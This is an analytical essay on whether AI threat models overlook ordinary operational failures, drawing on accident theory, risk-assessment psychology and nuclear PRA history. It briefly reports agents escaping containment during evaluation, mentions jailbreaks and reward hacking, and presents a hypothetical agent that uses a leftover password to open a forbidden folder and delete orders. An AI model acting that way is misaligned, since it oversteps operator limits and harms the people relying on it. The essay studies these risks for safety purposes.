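# Do AI threat models miss ordinary operational failures?

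## The question and the terms it depends on

People who study the risks of advanced AI write threat models, which are accounts of how serious harm could happen. They use these to decide what to test for and guard against. The best-known accounts feature a terrorist who gets a model's help with a weapon, or a model that turns on the people running it. Accidents in other industries have often had more ordinary causes, and the same can happen with AI. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed the car's brittle vision system, a weakness they already feared. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) explain in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that the engineers worried an over-sensitive brake would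 make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, at a time when a new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue that warnings about AI have dealt almost exclusively with systems that become too powerful, too autonomous or too misaligned to control, and have mostly ignored whether the organisations building them drift towards failure. Their evidence comes from three disasters outside AI, including the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island. They concede that these cases show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. Their criticism is plausible, but this evidence doesn't test it, and testing it requires defining its terms carefully.

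### Threat models, hazard analyses and barriers

"Threat model" is a term from computer security. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, distinguishes security, which protects a system from a hostile environment, from safety, which protects the environment from the system. Khlaaf concludes that threat modelling is a poor tool for finding the harms an AI system may cause, and belongs inside a wider safety assessment. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, objects more narrowly that the term implies a threat actor when some AI risks have none. An analyst who starts by looking for attackers is unlikely to find a failure that involves no attacker. Still, many people use the term loosely, for any path to severe harm, so the paths they include matter more than the term. Some of those paths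 end up in a frontier safety framework, an AI developer's published policy on which severe risks it tracks and what it does when a model reaches set thresholds.

A hazard analysis is a structured method for listing what can go wrong in a system before it does. In failure modes and effects analysis, for example, analysts consider how each part of a machine could fail and what would follow. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and it becomes a risk once someone estimates its likelihood and severity. In Khlaaf's example, the hazard is a language model whose biased output harms some groups more than others, and the analyst rates its severity "critical" and its likelihood between one in a thousand and one in ten.

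Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) does this for whole chains of failures. The analyst lists the chains, gives each step a probability and adds up the risk. In one chain for a reactor, the grid connection might fail, the backup generator might not start, and the batteries might run out before anyone restores power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's definition, *Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA)*, summarizes the method as working out what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences are. Regulators also choose design-basis accidents in advance, and a plant's builders must design it to withstand them.

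Uber's emergency brake was a barrier, meaning any technical or human safeguard that stands between a fault and harm. Reactor designers use multiple barriers, so a single fault usually hurts nobody. Engineers therefore collect precursors, which are events or degraded conditions that would have led to an accident had further failures followed. On 31 August 1982, during a routine test at the Calvert Cliffs plant, a loose nut let the linkage on a backup feedwater pump come apart, and the pump stopped working. Staff repaired it in about 45 minutes. But the plant had tripped, or shut down unexpectedly, nine days earlier, and analysts for the NRC treated the episode as a trip with that pump out of action. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, which NRC staff date to 1979, still screens plant reports this way. It counts a degraded condition as a precursor if the condition raised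 the probability of core damage by at least one in a million.

### Ordinary failures and adversaries

An ordinary operational failure is unintended harm that starts in routine work (a procedural slip, a wrong setting, a poor handover, neglected upkeep). Grey and Segerie (2025) describe a small example in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. While training GPT-2, an early language model, OpenAI researchers accidentally changed a plus to a minus in the code that rewarded good output. The model stayed fluent but learned to be as offensive as possible. The researchers were asleep and found out only when the run had finished. Agents, AI models given tools and left to carry out a task over many steps, introduce new slips of this kind. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) lists a retry loop with no limit and a mandate as broad as "resolve all complaints".

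An adversarial scenario is a path to harm in which a person or an AI system acts against the operator's intent and works around safeguards. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) describes a human attacker who feeds a model crafted text to get past its safety filters and make it write malicious code. When the AI system is the adversary, researchers speak of misalignment, which means that a model pursues something other than what its developer or user intended. Misalignment can be as minor as reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task in a way the task's designers did not intend.

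Two more terms come from older industries. A chemical-style accident happens when familiar materials or steps combine in an unplanned way, rather than through the exotic hazard people associate with the plant. For example, a worker at a nuclear fuel plant who pours acid into a tank that still holds solvent may burst the tank without the uranium being involved. Operational drift is the gradual move of everyday practice away from the conditions the safety analysis assumed. Scott Snook called this process practical drift in his study of how two US Army Black Hawk helicopters were accidentally shot down, killing 26 peacekeepers. *Practical drift and writing safety rules* (Leemann, 2011) quotes his definition, the "slow, steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedures". Unlike a slip, drift usually has no date, which makes it awkward to enter in a list of initiating events.

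### Three claims inside one charge

"Threat models miss ordinary failures" could mean that they omit ordinary paths altogether. Anyone can check that by reading them.

Threat models could also "miss" ordinary failures by listing them but giving them too little weight, which is much harder to establish by reading the models. Grey and Segerie sort AI risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and treat accidents as an "amplifier" of all three. Whether accidents deserve a higher rank depends on both how often they happen and how bad they get. In an illustration by the NRC, a unicyclist falls often but is rarely hurt, while a skydiver's parachute seldom fails but a failure may be fatal, and the skydiver runs the larger overall risk. Similarly, a thousand minor AI accidents would not by themselves show that threat models give accidents too little weight.

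A threat model can also list the faults and rate each one sensibly, but be wrong about how they combine. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes how analysts usually multiply the small failure probabilities of separate components, get a tiny number and ignore it. Suppose a system has four safeguards, each of which fails one time in a hundred. If they fail independently, all four fail together one time in a hundred million. But if a single overstretched team maintains all four, and there is one chance in a thousand that it has let them all lapse, the chance of losing all four is about one in a thousand. That is a hundred thousand times higher, although the estimate for each safeguard was right. Only a reconstruction of real failures, or an experiment, can expose this kind of error.

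The three claims roughly match a division that nuclear regulators use. In *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) separate completeness uncertainty (contributors to risk that are missing from the model), parameter uncertainty (doubtful input numbers) and model uncertainty (no agreed way to represent something, such as failures with a common cause). They also say that probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) typically leave out the effects of organisational factors, because analysts have not agreed how to include them. Nuclear engineers have refined PRA for decades, and it still has the same gap that critics suspect in AI threat models.

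### What "systematically" requires

A systematic mistake is an error that recurs in one direction. A single missed accident is weak evidence of one, since any forecaster misses some. If analysts overrate the risk of sabotage at one plant and underrate it at the next, they are inaccurate, but their errors are not systematic.

Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, show how such an error can arise with nobody being careless. A PRA adds up the causes that the analyst knows. If known and unknown causes are independent, the total probability of failure is

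P(total) = P(known) + P(unknown) − P(known) × P(unknown)

and an analyst who reports P(known) as the total has silently set P(unknown) to zero. Say the known causes come to 10%, while experience with similar machines suggests a total of 30%. The unknown causes must then carry (0.30 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or about 22%, more than twice the share in the model. Leaving out causes can only push the answer down (padded estimates for the known causes may push it back up). Everett and Dezfuli, the latter of NASA, report that the early risk assessment for the Space Shuttle captured only a small fraction of the risk that later came to light.

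That gives the error a direction, but the charge against AI threat models also requires the missing causes to be disproportionately ordinary ones. A threat model that overlooks as many attacks as slips is incomplete but not biased towards attacks. Everett and Dezfuli say that the scenarios missing from a PRA typically involve organisational problems or complex interactions within the system, which fits the charge. But their main example is a spacecraft that nobody was trying to sabotage, so it cannot show that analysts pay more attention to attacks than to ordinary faults.

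Studying only the disasters that surprised experts would also bias the answer toward finding that experts miss things. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, since the full record of drift exists only after the failure it is supposed to predict. A fair test also has to count the accidents that experts foresaw and the ordinary failures they worried about that never happened.

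### Why "accident or attack" is a poor pair of boxes

An obvious way to count is to sort cases into accidents and attacks and compare the totals. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* uses this division as the basic distinction between its two fields. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 AI incidents, coders decide whether each harm arose from the provider's intended use or from misuse.

AI cases can fall on both sides of that line. A model may act against its operator's intent and succeed only because a routine control was missing. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their containment and compromised another organisation's systems. This was technically an intrusion, but it was also a failure in OpenAI's own testing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that both labels describe only the last step in the causal chain, the person who misused the technology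 or the system that misbehaved. They suggest that after an avalanche it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off.

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" means existential risk), went further and asked people to stop using the dichotomy without caveats. "Accident" makes a catastrophe sound unforeseeable, but Krueger expects reckless deployment by people who should have known better. "Misuse" suggests someone who intends harm, but almost nobody wants to destroy the world, and many people would accept a little more risk for a large personal gain.

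Many of the replies on the forum LessWrong contested what the word "accident" implies. Rohin Shah noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Steven Byrnes made much the same point about Three Mile Island. They seem to be right about how people use the word, but that does not justify dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse, and Byrnes ended up agreeing that the division is a bad one for existential risk. His example was a war in which each side's AI does what its generals want and everyone dies in the crossfire, with no malfunction and no misuse. The best defence of the division came from a commenter called zeshen, who argued by analogy that mistaking a real gun for a prop calls for better safety protocols, while a school shooting calls for laws and security. The labels can therefore help identify a remedy, and Krueger granted that they might be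 useful in "some very limited contexts".

Adding "structural risk" as a third category alongside accident and misuse does not help much. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post by Whittlestone and a colleague, treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, by asking what incentives pushed people towards it. The post allowed that the Uber crash was partly an accident, and a commenter objected that the engineers must have known the car would be less safe. The discussion under the post also mentioned a legal scale that runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to accident. The engineers belong somewhere in the middle of that scale, which neither misuse nor accident covers.

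Engineers who assess flight controls and reactors already consider threats and ordinary failures together. In one assessment, they ask whether the system keeps working under human error, insider threats or broken components. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends this approach for AI and notes that such audits are still uncommon in the field.

### Four questions for every case

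*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) keeps apart misalignment, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment as things that can start a catastrophe, and adds that they can interact and need not call for the same safeguards. That is a reason to ask about the start, the intent and the safeguard separately:

1. What started it?
2. Did any person or system act against the operator's intent?
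3. Which barrier was absent or had decayed?
4. Had anyone named the path in advance?

Suppose a mail-order firm has an agent that deletes old test files every night. An engineer gives it an administrator's password for a one-off job, then forgets to mention this in the handover before going on leave. Three weeks later, the agent runs into a locked folder. It has been instructed to leave locked folders alone, but it finds the password in a settings file, opens the folder and deletes the firm's customer orders. The nightly backup stopped running in spring, and nobody has read the warnings.

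The incident began with a poor handover. No person meant any harm, but the agent did act against its operator's intent and worked around a safeguard to do so. One barrier was absent, since nothing made the password expire, and another, the backup, had decayed. The fourth answer depends on the firm's threat model. If it covers only thieves and runaway AI models, the firm omitted the path. If it lists leftover passwords as trivial, the firm gave the path too little weight. If it rates passwords, agents and backups sensibly but separately, the firm misjudged how they combine. A coder who could only choose between "accident" and "attack" would have lost most of this detail.

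If an outsider had planted the instruction to delete the orders, the first two answers would change but the third would not, and an expiry date on the password would have stopped either version that night. After that night, an outsider will look for another way in, and an agent that persists with its task may do the same, but a forgotten password on its own leads to no further attempts. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats this as the main departure from nuclear practice. Alignment research adopts the regulators' concern with worst cases and adds an adversarial component that high-reliability engineering largely does not face.

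## Theories and experiments on why analysts overlook ordinary failures

Safety researchers have four main explanations for why accidents in hazardous industries surprise the people who analysed the risks. Charles Perrow points to small faults that combine in unforeseen ways, Jens Rasmussen to constant pressure to reduce cost and effort, Diane Vaughan to organisations getting used to warning signs, and Nancy Leveson to the habit of looking for broken parts. All four mainly studied accidents that had no attacker, so their theories can explain why an analyst would miss an ordinary failure, but not why the same analyst would be better at anticipating sabotage.

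### Perrow's normal accidents

Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, assumes that any part of a system can fail, including its design, procedures and operators. Engineers know this, so they add alarms, backups and buffers. Occasionally, two or more small failures interact in a way nobody anticipated, get past those safeguards and confuse the operators. If the system is also tightly coupled, meaning its steps follow one another quickly, in a fixed order and with little slack, the trouble spreads before anyone understands it. Perrow calls this a normal accident, or system accident, because it follows from the system's design, even if it rarely happens.

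The interactions have to be complex, meaning that parts of the system can affect each other by hidden or unplanned routes, as in a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another. An assembly line isn't complex in this sense, because a fault in the middle won't interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher.

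Four failures coincided at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators followed their training and cut back the high-pressure injection of cooling water, which made things worse. An analyst could have rated each failure accurately and still missed the accident they caused together.

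Perrow's theory covers fewer accidents than people often assume, because system accidents are far rarer than component failure accidents, which he considers preventable. He counts Chernobyl, the Challenger shuttle disaster and the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India as preventable because designers, managers and workers all made large mistakes. He explains such accidents by production pressure, by investigators who stop once they have blamed an operator, and by companies that leave the public to bear the consequences. Most ordinary operational failures, such as a skipped check or a wrong setting, look more like these than like Three Mile Island, which was a system accident. Anyone who cites Perrow to argue that AI accidents are inevitable has to show that they will be system accidents.

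*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that the accident record doesn't fit Perrow's prediction that complex, tightly coupled industries have more system accidents than others. Commercial aircraft and nuclear weapons are in Perrow's riskiest group, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Mining, which Perrow rates as fairly simple and loosely coupled, has always been dangerous. Perrow can answer that miners die in component failure accidents, which his theory doesn't try to predict. That answer is fair, but it means overall accident rates can't confirm the theory either.

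Leveson and colleagues also quote Perrow admitting that he may have judged how complex some industries were partly from how often they had accidents, which would make the argument circular. A better test would measure complexity and coupling from the designs first and count accidents afterwards. Perrow mentions a study of petrochemical plants by Wolf and Berniker that measured both properties and supported his theory. He also reports some contrary evidence from the year 2000, when the date change caused many computers to fail but the failures stayed isolated. He concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought.

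### Organisations that rarely fail

The main reply to Perrow came from Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley, who studied organisations that run hazardous systems for years with few accidents. Matthews (2005), in *Nuclear Safety*, describes how these researchers spent many hours observing nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. Staff valued safety highly, kept looking for small errors and reported them. A second person or device could catch a slip, and in an emergency the people closest to the problem made the decisions. On this view, good management can keep small failures from combining, even in a system that Perrow would call accident-prone.

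A major accident at an organisation with all these habits would count against the theory. So would a set of careless organisations with equally good records, but the researchers could not have found those, because they chose organisations for their good records. Leveson and colleagues add that the examples were unusually favourable. Designers deliberately made the air traffic control system loosely coupled, with separate sectors and wide gaps between aircraft. The researchers watched aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could postpone landings in bad weather. La Porte and a co-author themselves wrote that such organisations have "nearly full knowledge" of the technical side of their work, and that their technology changes slowly. An AI developer that releases new models every few months and cannot fully explain how they work has neither advantage.

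A low accident count can also mislead analysts about the risk of a catastrophe. Matthews reports that radiation caused only four of the 453 accidental deaths in the US nuclear weapons complex over 61 years, which supports the idea that the best-known hazard is not the one that usually kills people. But Matthews warns that analysts can learn little about the chance of a catastrophe from the frequency of small accidents, and notes that there was no sign of trouble in NASA's safety figures before either the Challenger or the Columbia disaster.

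Even so, the Berkeley research weakens Perrow's pessimism. An inevitable accident may not matter much if the expected wait is longer than the plant's working life. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, credit this point to Shrivastava and colleagues, who tried to reconcile the two theories by taking time into account. Shrivastava and colleagues argue that a well-run organisation controls its hazards at first. Its staff then drift from the written procedures, usually to save effort, and nothing bad happens. Finally, an emergency requires close coordination that they no longer know how to provide.

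### Why practice drifts

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, attributed the drift to pressures on people at work. An organisation can operate only within certain limits. It goes bankrupt if it produces too little, its staff can't do the work if it becomes too hard, and it has an accident if it takes too many risks. Managers try to avoid bankruptcy and workers try to avoid overwork, and both efforts tend to move the organisation towards an accident. People notice at once when a shortcut saves money or effort, but often can't see how much it reduced the safety margin. In the caption to his diagram of these limits, Rasmussen predicts that behaviour will "very likely migrate toward the boundary of acceptable performance" (reproduced in Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries*, 2021).

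Many people can contribute to the drift without knowing what the others are doing. Rasmussen's example was the ferry disaster at Zeebrugge in Belgium. Leveson and colleagues recount that different people made decisions about the ship's design, harbour, cargo, passengers, timetable and operation. Each decision could look correct to the person making it, but together they led to the accident. By that stage, the particular slip that sets off the disaster hardly matters, because without it another slip would have done so. An analyst who listed likely slips on the day the ferry entered service would have been describing the operation as it was before the drift.

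Rasmussen's theory would be hard to defend if organisations under heavy cost pressure usually kept their safety margins. Testing this means measuring the margins before an accident, which is difficult, and case studies of disasters can't do it because they leave out the organisations that stopped drifting before an accident. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift. The simulation shows that the theory is coherent, but it is weak evidence that real organisations behave this way because the modellers built Rasmussen's pressures into it. Drift can also reverse. Matthews describes a cycle, proposed by the psychologist James Reason, in which managers relax controls until an accident happens, tighten them, and relax them again once output has suffered and operations seem safe.

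Vaughan's explanation focuses less on pressure than on how people interpret evidence. In her study of the Challenger disaster, she asked why engineers kept approving flights although hot gas was damaging the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. The original design did not allow for this damage. When engineers first found it, they treated it as a warning, investigated, decided that the risk was acceptable and let the shuttle fly again. Similar damage then seemed less alarming because they had seen it before. Each decision changed what counted as normal, and nobody had to break a rule. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, the idea that Barkett and colleagues apply to AI developers.

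Leveson and colleagues point out that the failure of Challenger's first O-ring caused the backup ring to fail too, and that engineers' confidence in the backup contributed to the decision to launch in cold weather. An analyst who took the earlier successful flights as proof of a safety margin would have made the same mistake.

Documents showing that managers launched despite thinking the danger unacceptable would count against Vaughan's theory, because the launch would then have been a deliberate gamble. Testing the theory also requires a comparison with accepted anomalies that never hurt anyone. Engineers have to accept some imperfections or nothing would ever fly, and hindsight makes it easy to pick out the one they shouldn't have accepted.

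### Leveson: accidents in which nothing breaks

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 even though, according to the accepted explanation, every part worked as specified. When the landing legs unfolded, their sensors produced a brief false signal, which engineers knew was normal. The programmers had been told that such a signal would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines while the lander was still in the air. Leveson and colleagues use the case to distinguish reliability from safety. A component is reliable if it meets its specification, but a system built from reliable components can still be unsafe.

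Leveson therefore treats safety as a matter of control. Every system must respect certain constraints. For example, the power must be off whenever the door to a high-voltage cabinet is open. A controller, which may be a person or a computer, has to enforce each constraint. To do this, it needs an accurate picture of the system and feedback to keep that picture up to date. If the feedback is missing or wrong, the controller may do something that would be right in the assumed situation but is disastrous in the real one. Managers and regulators can fail in the same way. For example, a health minister who receives no reports of bad water may conclude that the water is fine.

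On this theory, analysts overlook accidents because they ask how each part could break. Analysts who use STPA, Leveson's method of hazard analysis, ask instead how control could fail. Others have since applied STPA to AI. If analysts who use it found no more real hazards than analysts who list component failures, that would count against the theory's practical value. The theory is harder to refute, since almost any accident can be described afterwards as a failure of control. Its advantage over Perrow's theory is that it doesn't treat accidents as inevitable. Engineers can remove a hazard or simplify a design, whereas Perrow's critics and supporters had mostly argued about backups.

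### What people forget when a list is incomplete

The four theories concern organisations and machines, but psychologists have studied the judgement of the people who use the analyses. They have often used a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, used the example of a car that won't start. The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and vandalism, plus one for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of 100 such breakdowns belonged to each branch. Other participants got a tree with several branches removed.

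Suppose people who see the full tree attribute 40 of every 100 breakdowns to the ignition, the starting system and vandalism, and 8 to "all other problems". People who see a tree without those three branches should attribute 48 to "all other problems". In the experiment, people who saw the shortened tree barely raised their estimate for that category, so they must have assigned most of the missing cases to the branches they could see. Their failure to account for the missing branches is the human counterpart of the incompleteness that Everett and Dezfuli describe in risk assessments.

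*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate than others but still did not fully adjust for the missing branches.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons why people overlook causes missing from a fault tree. People may fail to think of unlisted causes, be unsure what belongs under "other", or trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The remedy for a threat model depends on which reason applies. If readers trust the model too much, they might only need a clear statement of what it leaves out, but if they can't think of the missing causes, they need to see records of past failures.

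Fischhoff and colleagues also found that when they split one branch into two, people judged its causes to be more important, although nothing had been added. This result is less famous but may matter more for AI. If a threat model gives separate entries to biological, chemical and cyber attacks but puts every kind of operational error under "accidents", readers may underrate the accidents because of the layout alone. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI threat models, but it would be easy to do.

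These results don't show that people overlook accidents more than attacks. Vandalism was one of the branches, and an analyst who left it out would presumably underrate it. Researchers could test for bias directly by giving AI risk analysts trees with either the operational or the deliberate causes removed and recording which gap they noticed more often.

### The pull of a detailed story

A detailed scenario can never be more probable than the broader event that contains it. A flood caused by an earthquake, for example, can't be more likely than a flood from any cause. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people often judge the detailed scenario more likely. In April 1982 they asked one group of students for the probability that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. Another group estimated the probability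 of an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. The average estimates (geometric means) were 2.2% for a flood from any cause and 3.1% for one caused by an earthquake.

Professional forecasters did no better. In a similar study at a conference in Istanbul, 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, were split into two groups. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average was 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension, and their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high. No forecaster saw both versions, so none contradicted themselves directly. The test is still realistic because a reader of a threat model usually sees the detailed scenario without the broader event next to it.

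Another of their experiments tested whether adding a motive makes an act seem more likely. Students read about a secretive businessman with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked several possible conclusions of a police investigation. One was that he had killed an employee, and some students were also told that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police. Half of the students who saw this motive ranked the killing as more likely than another option, drug addiction, compared with 23% of those who didn't. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to have this effect when it is plausible and explains the act, but doesn't come to mind unprompted. Because attackers have motives, the same effect may make attacks seem more likely relative to failures without a motive, such as a forgotten setting.

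They also warned that thinking in scenarios biases people towards expecting a plan to succeed. Success is easy to imagine as one story because it is a single chain of likely steps. A careful plan can fail in many ways, each of them unlikely, so no single story captures the chance of failure, even when the total probability is just as high. An attack is a plan, whereas routine work can go wrong at dozens of unrelated points. The bias should therefore make people overestimate both the chance of attacks that need every step to go right and the chance that an operator's own procedures will work.

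There are reasons to be careful with this argument. Adding an earthquake to the scenario made a flood seem more likely, even though an earthquake has no motive, so vivid detail should make an accident seem more likely too. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors and said the results do not measure how common such errors are. They also thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is possible, which is often all that people writing threat models want.

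Small changes in the question can also remove much of the error. In a problem about heart attacks, 65% of students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. The error rate fell to 25% when the researchers asked for numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11% when they also asked first how many of the men were over 55. An analyst who breaks a scenario into steps and counts cases may avoid the mistake. None of the participants were AI risk analysts, and none had weeks to work on a problem with colleagues who could correct them.

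### Seven teams, one ammonia plant

A European project called ASSURANCE came closer to professional conditions. Between 1998 and 2001, seven expert teams analysed the same ammonia storage plant, which had tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that the teams' scenarios differed substantially in detail, but all seven teams identified the most important hazards. This is some evidence that experts don't routinely leave out whole categories of accident.

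The teams' frequency estimates for the same event, however, differed by a factor of up to 10,000 or more. Some of the difference came from misunderstandings, such as how much pipe to count, so the organisers fixed those assumptions and asked the teams to recalculate. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates then fell to a factor of 100 or less for seven of the eleven common scenarios. It stayed at about 14,000 for an accident in which the arm that unloads a truck breaks or comes loose. One team expected this about once in 480 years, and another about once in 7 million years.

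The team with the highest estimate had divided the accident into four causes: a mechanical break, a truck that moves by accident, a defective flange (the rim where two pipes join) and a badly connected flange. Published failure rates existed only for the mechanical break. The team had to guess the other three, and those guesses made up most of its total, which was 350 times the next-highest estimate. Lauridsen and colleagues call this exceptionally pessimistic. They may be right, but a truck that moves too soon and a badly made connection are ordinary failures that a table of equipment data would leave out. Without a long record of real unloading accidents, nobody can say whether this team overestimated the risk or the others underestimated it.

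The teams agreed much better on how to rank the accidents by likelihood. All six that calculated probabilities put the catastrophic rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely. The seventh counted how many independent things had to go wrong, without considering how likely each was, and put the same rupture among the most likely. So a ranking can hold up despite large errors in the estimated probabilities, but it depends heavily on the method. Analysts who count the safeguards in a threat model without checking their quality could go wrong in the same way.

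ASSURANCE can't show whether professionals overlook ordinary failures, because the organisers excluded detailed analysis of human and managerial factors from the start. They also compared the teams' results with each other rather than with later accidents, so the comparison could not reveal failures that all seven teams missed. The project does show that a team's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. In an earlier European exercise cited by Lauridsen and colleagues, the error ranges that individual teams gave were much narrower than the differences between the teams.

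### Early uses of accident theory for AI

Several researchers applied Perrow's theory to AI before there were many serious AI accidents to study. In 2018 Matthijs Maas argued that even narrow AI applications are often opaque, closely linked to other systems and exposed to competition. He expected their errors to spread quickly and be hard to detect in time. In 2023 Federico Bianchi and co-authors similarly predicted that AI systems would increasingly interact with each other directly, which would couple them more tightly and make major accidents hard to avoid.

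Williams and Yampolskiy combined Perrow's theory with high-reliability research and the idea of practical drift. They predicted more normal accidents as AI components become more complex and take on broader roles, because operators will understand less of what the system is doing. Of the 92 incidents then in a public database of AI failures, they found some malicious intent in only eight. Two were cases of hacking, three involved people manipulating a system into showing or producing offensive content, and one was a faked recording of a public official. In the other two, the AI system itself was arguably the hostile party. One involved a video game opponent that exploited a bug to overpower players, and the other involved Wikipedia bots that kept undoing each other's edits.

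If the database is representative, the count of eight in 92 suggests that most reported AI failures are unintentional. Perrow's theory of normal accidents predicts accidents in which several minor faults interact, in systems too tightly coupled for anyone to step in. The count doesn't show that the unintentional failures are of this kind, since a single faulty component can also cause one. A general rise in AI accidents wouldn't show it either, because the number would rise anyway as more people used AI.

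Williams and Yampolskiy's warning about AI systems that explain their own failures is easier to check. Developers often add such explanations to make AI safer, but an explanation module is also a new part that can fail. At Three Mile Island, two pressure gauges that disagreed added to the operators' confusion. Williams and Yampolskiy argue that an AI system that reports only that something has gone wrong is easier to repair than one that gives a convincing but false reason.

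## Power reactors: predicted accidents compared with operating records

Nuclear power is the best-documented industry for comparing predicted accidents with real ones. Engineers published numerical predictions in 1975, and the US regulator has since scored hundreds of incidents by how close they came to damaging a reactor core.

### The accident that designers planned for

A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, because radioactive decay in the fuel keeps producing heat. Engineers in the 1950s knew that a reactor could melt if it lost its cooling water, but they couldn't say how likely this was. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes an early attempt to estimate the probability of a reactor disaster. In 1950 a safety committee noted that other industries estimated such probabilities, and said that a one-in-a-million chance would ease its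 concerns. General Electric, which ran the government's reactors at Hanford, tried to produce an estimate but had too little operating experience and computing power.

Regulators therefore chose design-basis accidents by judging which severe accidents seemed credible, without using probabilities. The best known was a sudden, complete break of the largest pipe carrying cooling water. Designers also had to assume that an important piece of emergency equipment would fail at the same time. Regulators reasoned that a plant able to survive the worst break could survive any smaller one.

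A plant can be well prepared for a large break but not for a small leak. After a large break, the pressure drops far enough for powerful low-pressure pumps to flood the core automatically. After a small leak, the pressure stays high, so only special high-pressure pumps can force water in. The leak may also last for hours, which gives the operators time to fix the problem or make it worse.

### What WASH-1400 added

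The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) tried to cover every important route to a meltdown and estimate how likely each was. Norman Rasmussen of MIT (no connection with Jens Rasmussen's theory of drift) directed the work, which took about 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. The team considered losses of cooling water and "transients", which are disturbances that require the reactor to shut down. A transient can lead to a meltdown if the shutdown system or the later cooling fails.

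The team used event trees, which start with one disturbance and branch wherever a safeguard can work or fail. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each branch. In an example with invented numbers, a reactor loses its normal feedwater once a year. Pressure rises, and a relief valve opens to let out steam. The valve sticks open one time in 50. When it does, the operators fail to notice one time in 10, and emergency cooling fails one time in 100.

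| What happens after the feedwater stops | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The relief valve closes normally | 0.98 | 98% |
| The valve sticks, but operators close a second valve behind it | 0.02 × 0.9 | 1.8% |
| The valve sticks and nobody notices, but emergency cooling works | 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.99 | 0.198% |
| The valve sticks, nobody notices and emergency cooling fails | 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.002% |

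The last row gives the probability of a meltdown, which is one in 50,000 per year. If a large pipe broke once in 10,000 years and emergency cooling again failed one time in 100, the probability of a meltdown from a broken pipe would be one in a million per year. The sticking valve would therefore be 20 times as likely to cause a meltdown as the pipe break that designers had prepared for.

These figures treat the failures as independent. But a misleading gauge could both hide the leak and lead the operators to think the reactor has too much water, in which case they may switch off the emergency cooling themselves. If they do so half the time, the last factor rises from 0.01 to 0.5 and the chance of a meltdown becomes one in 1,000, 50 times the tree's estimate.

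Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. They said their accident probabilities were uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction. The record at the time could hardly confirm or refute the estimate, since comparable US reactors had run for only about 200 reactor-years, without any fuel melting.

### The Lewis review

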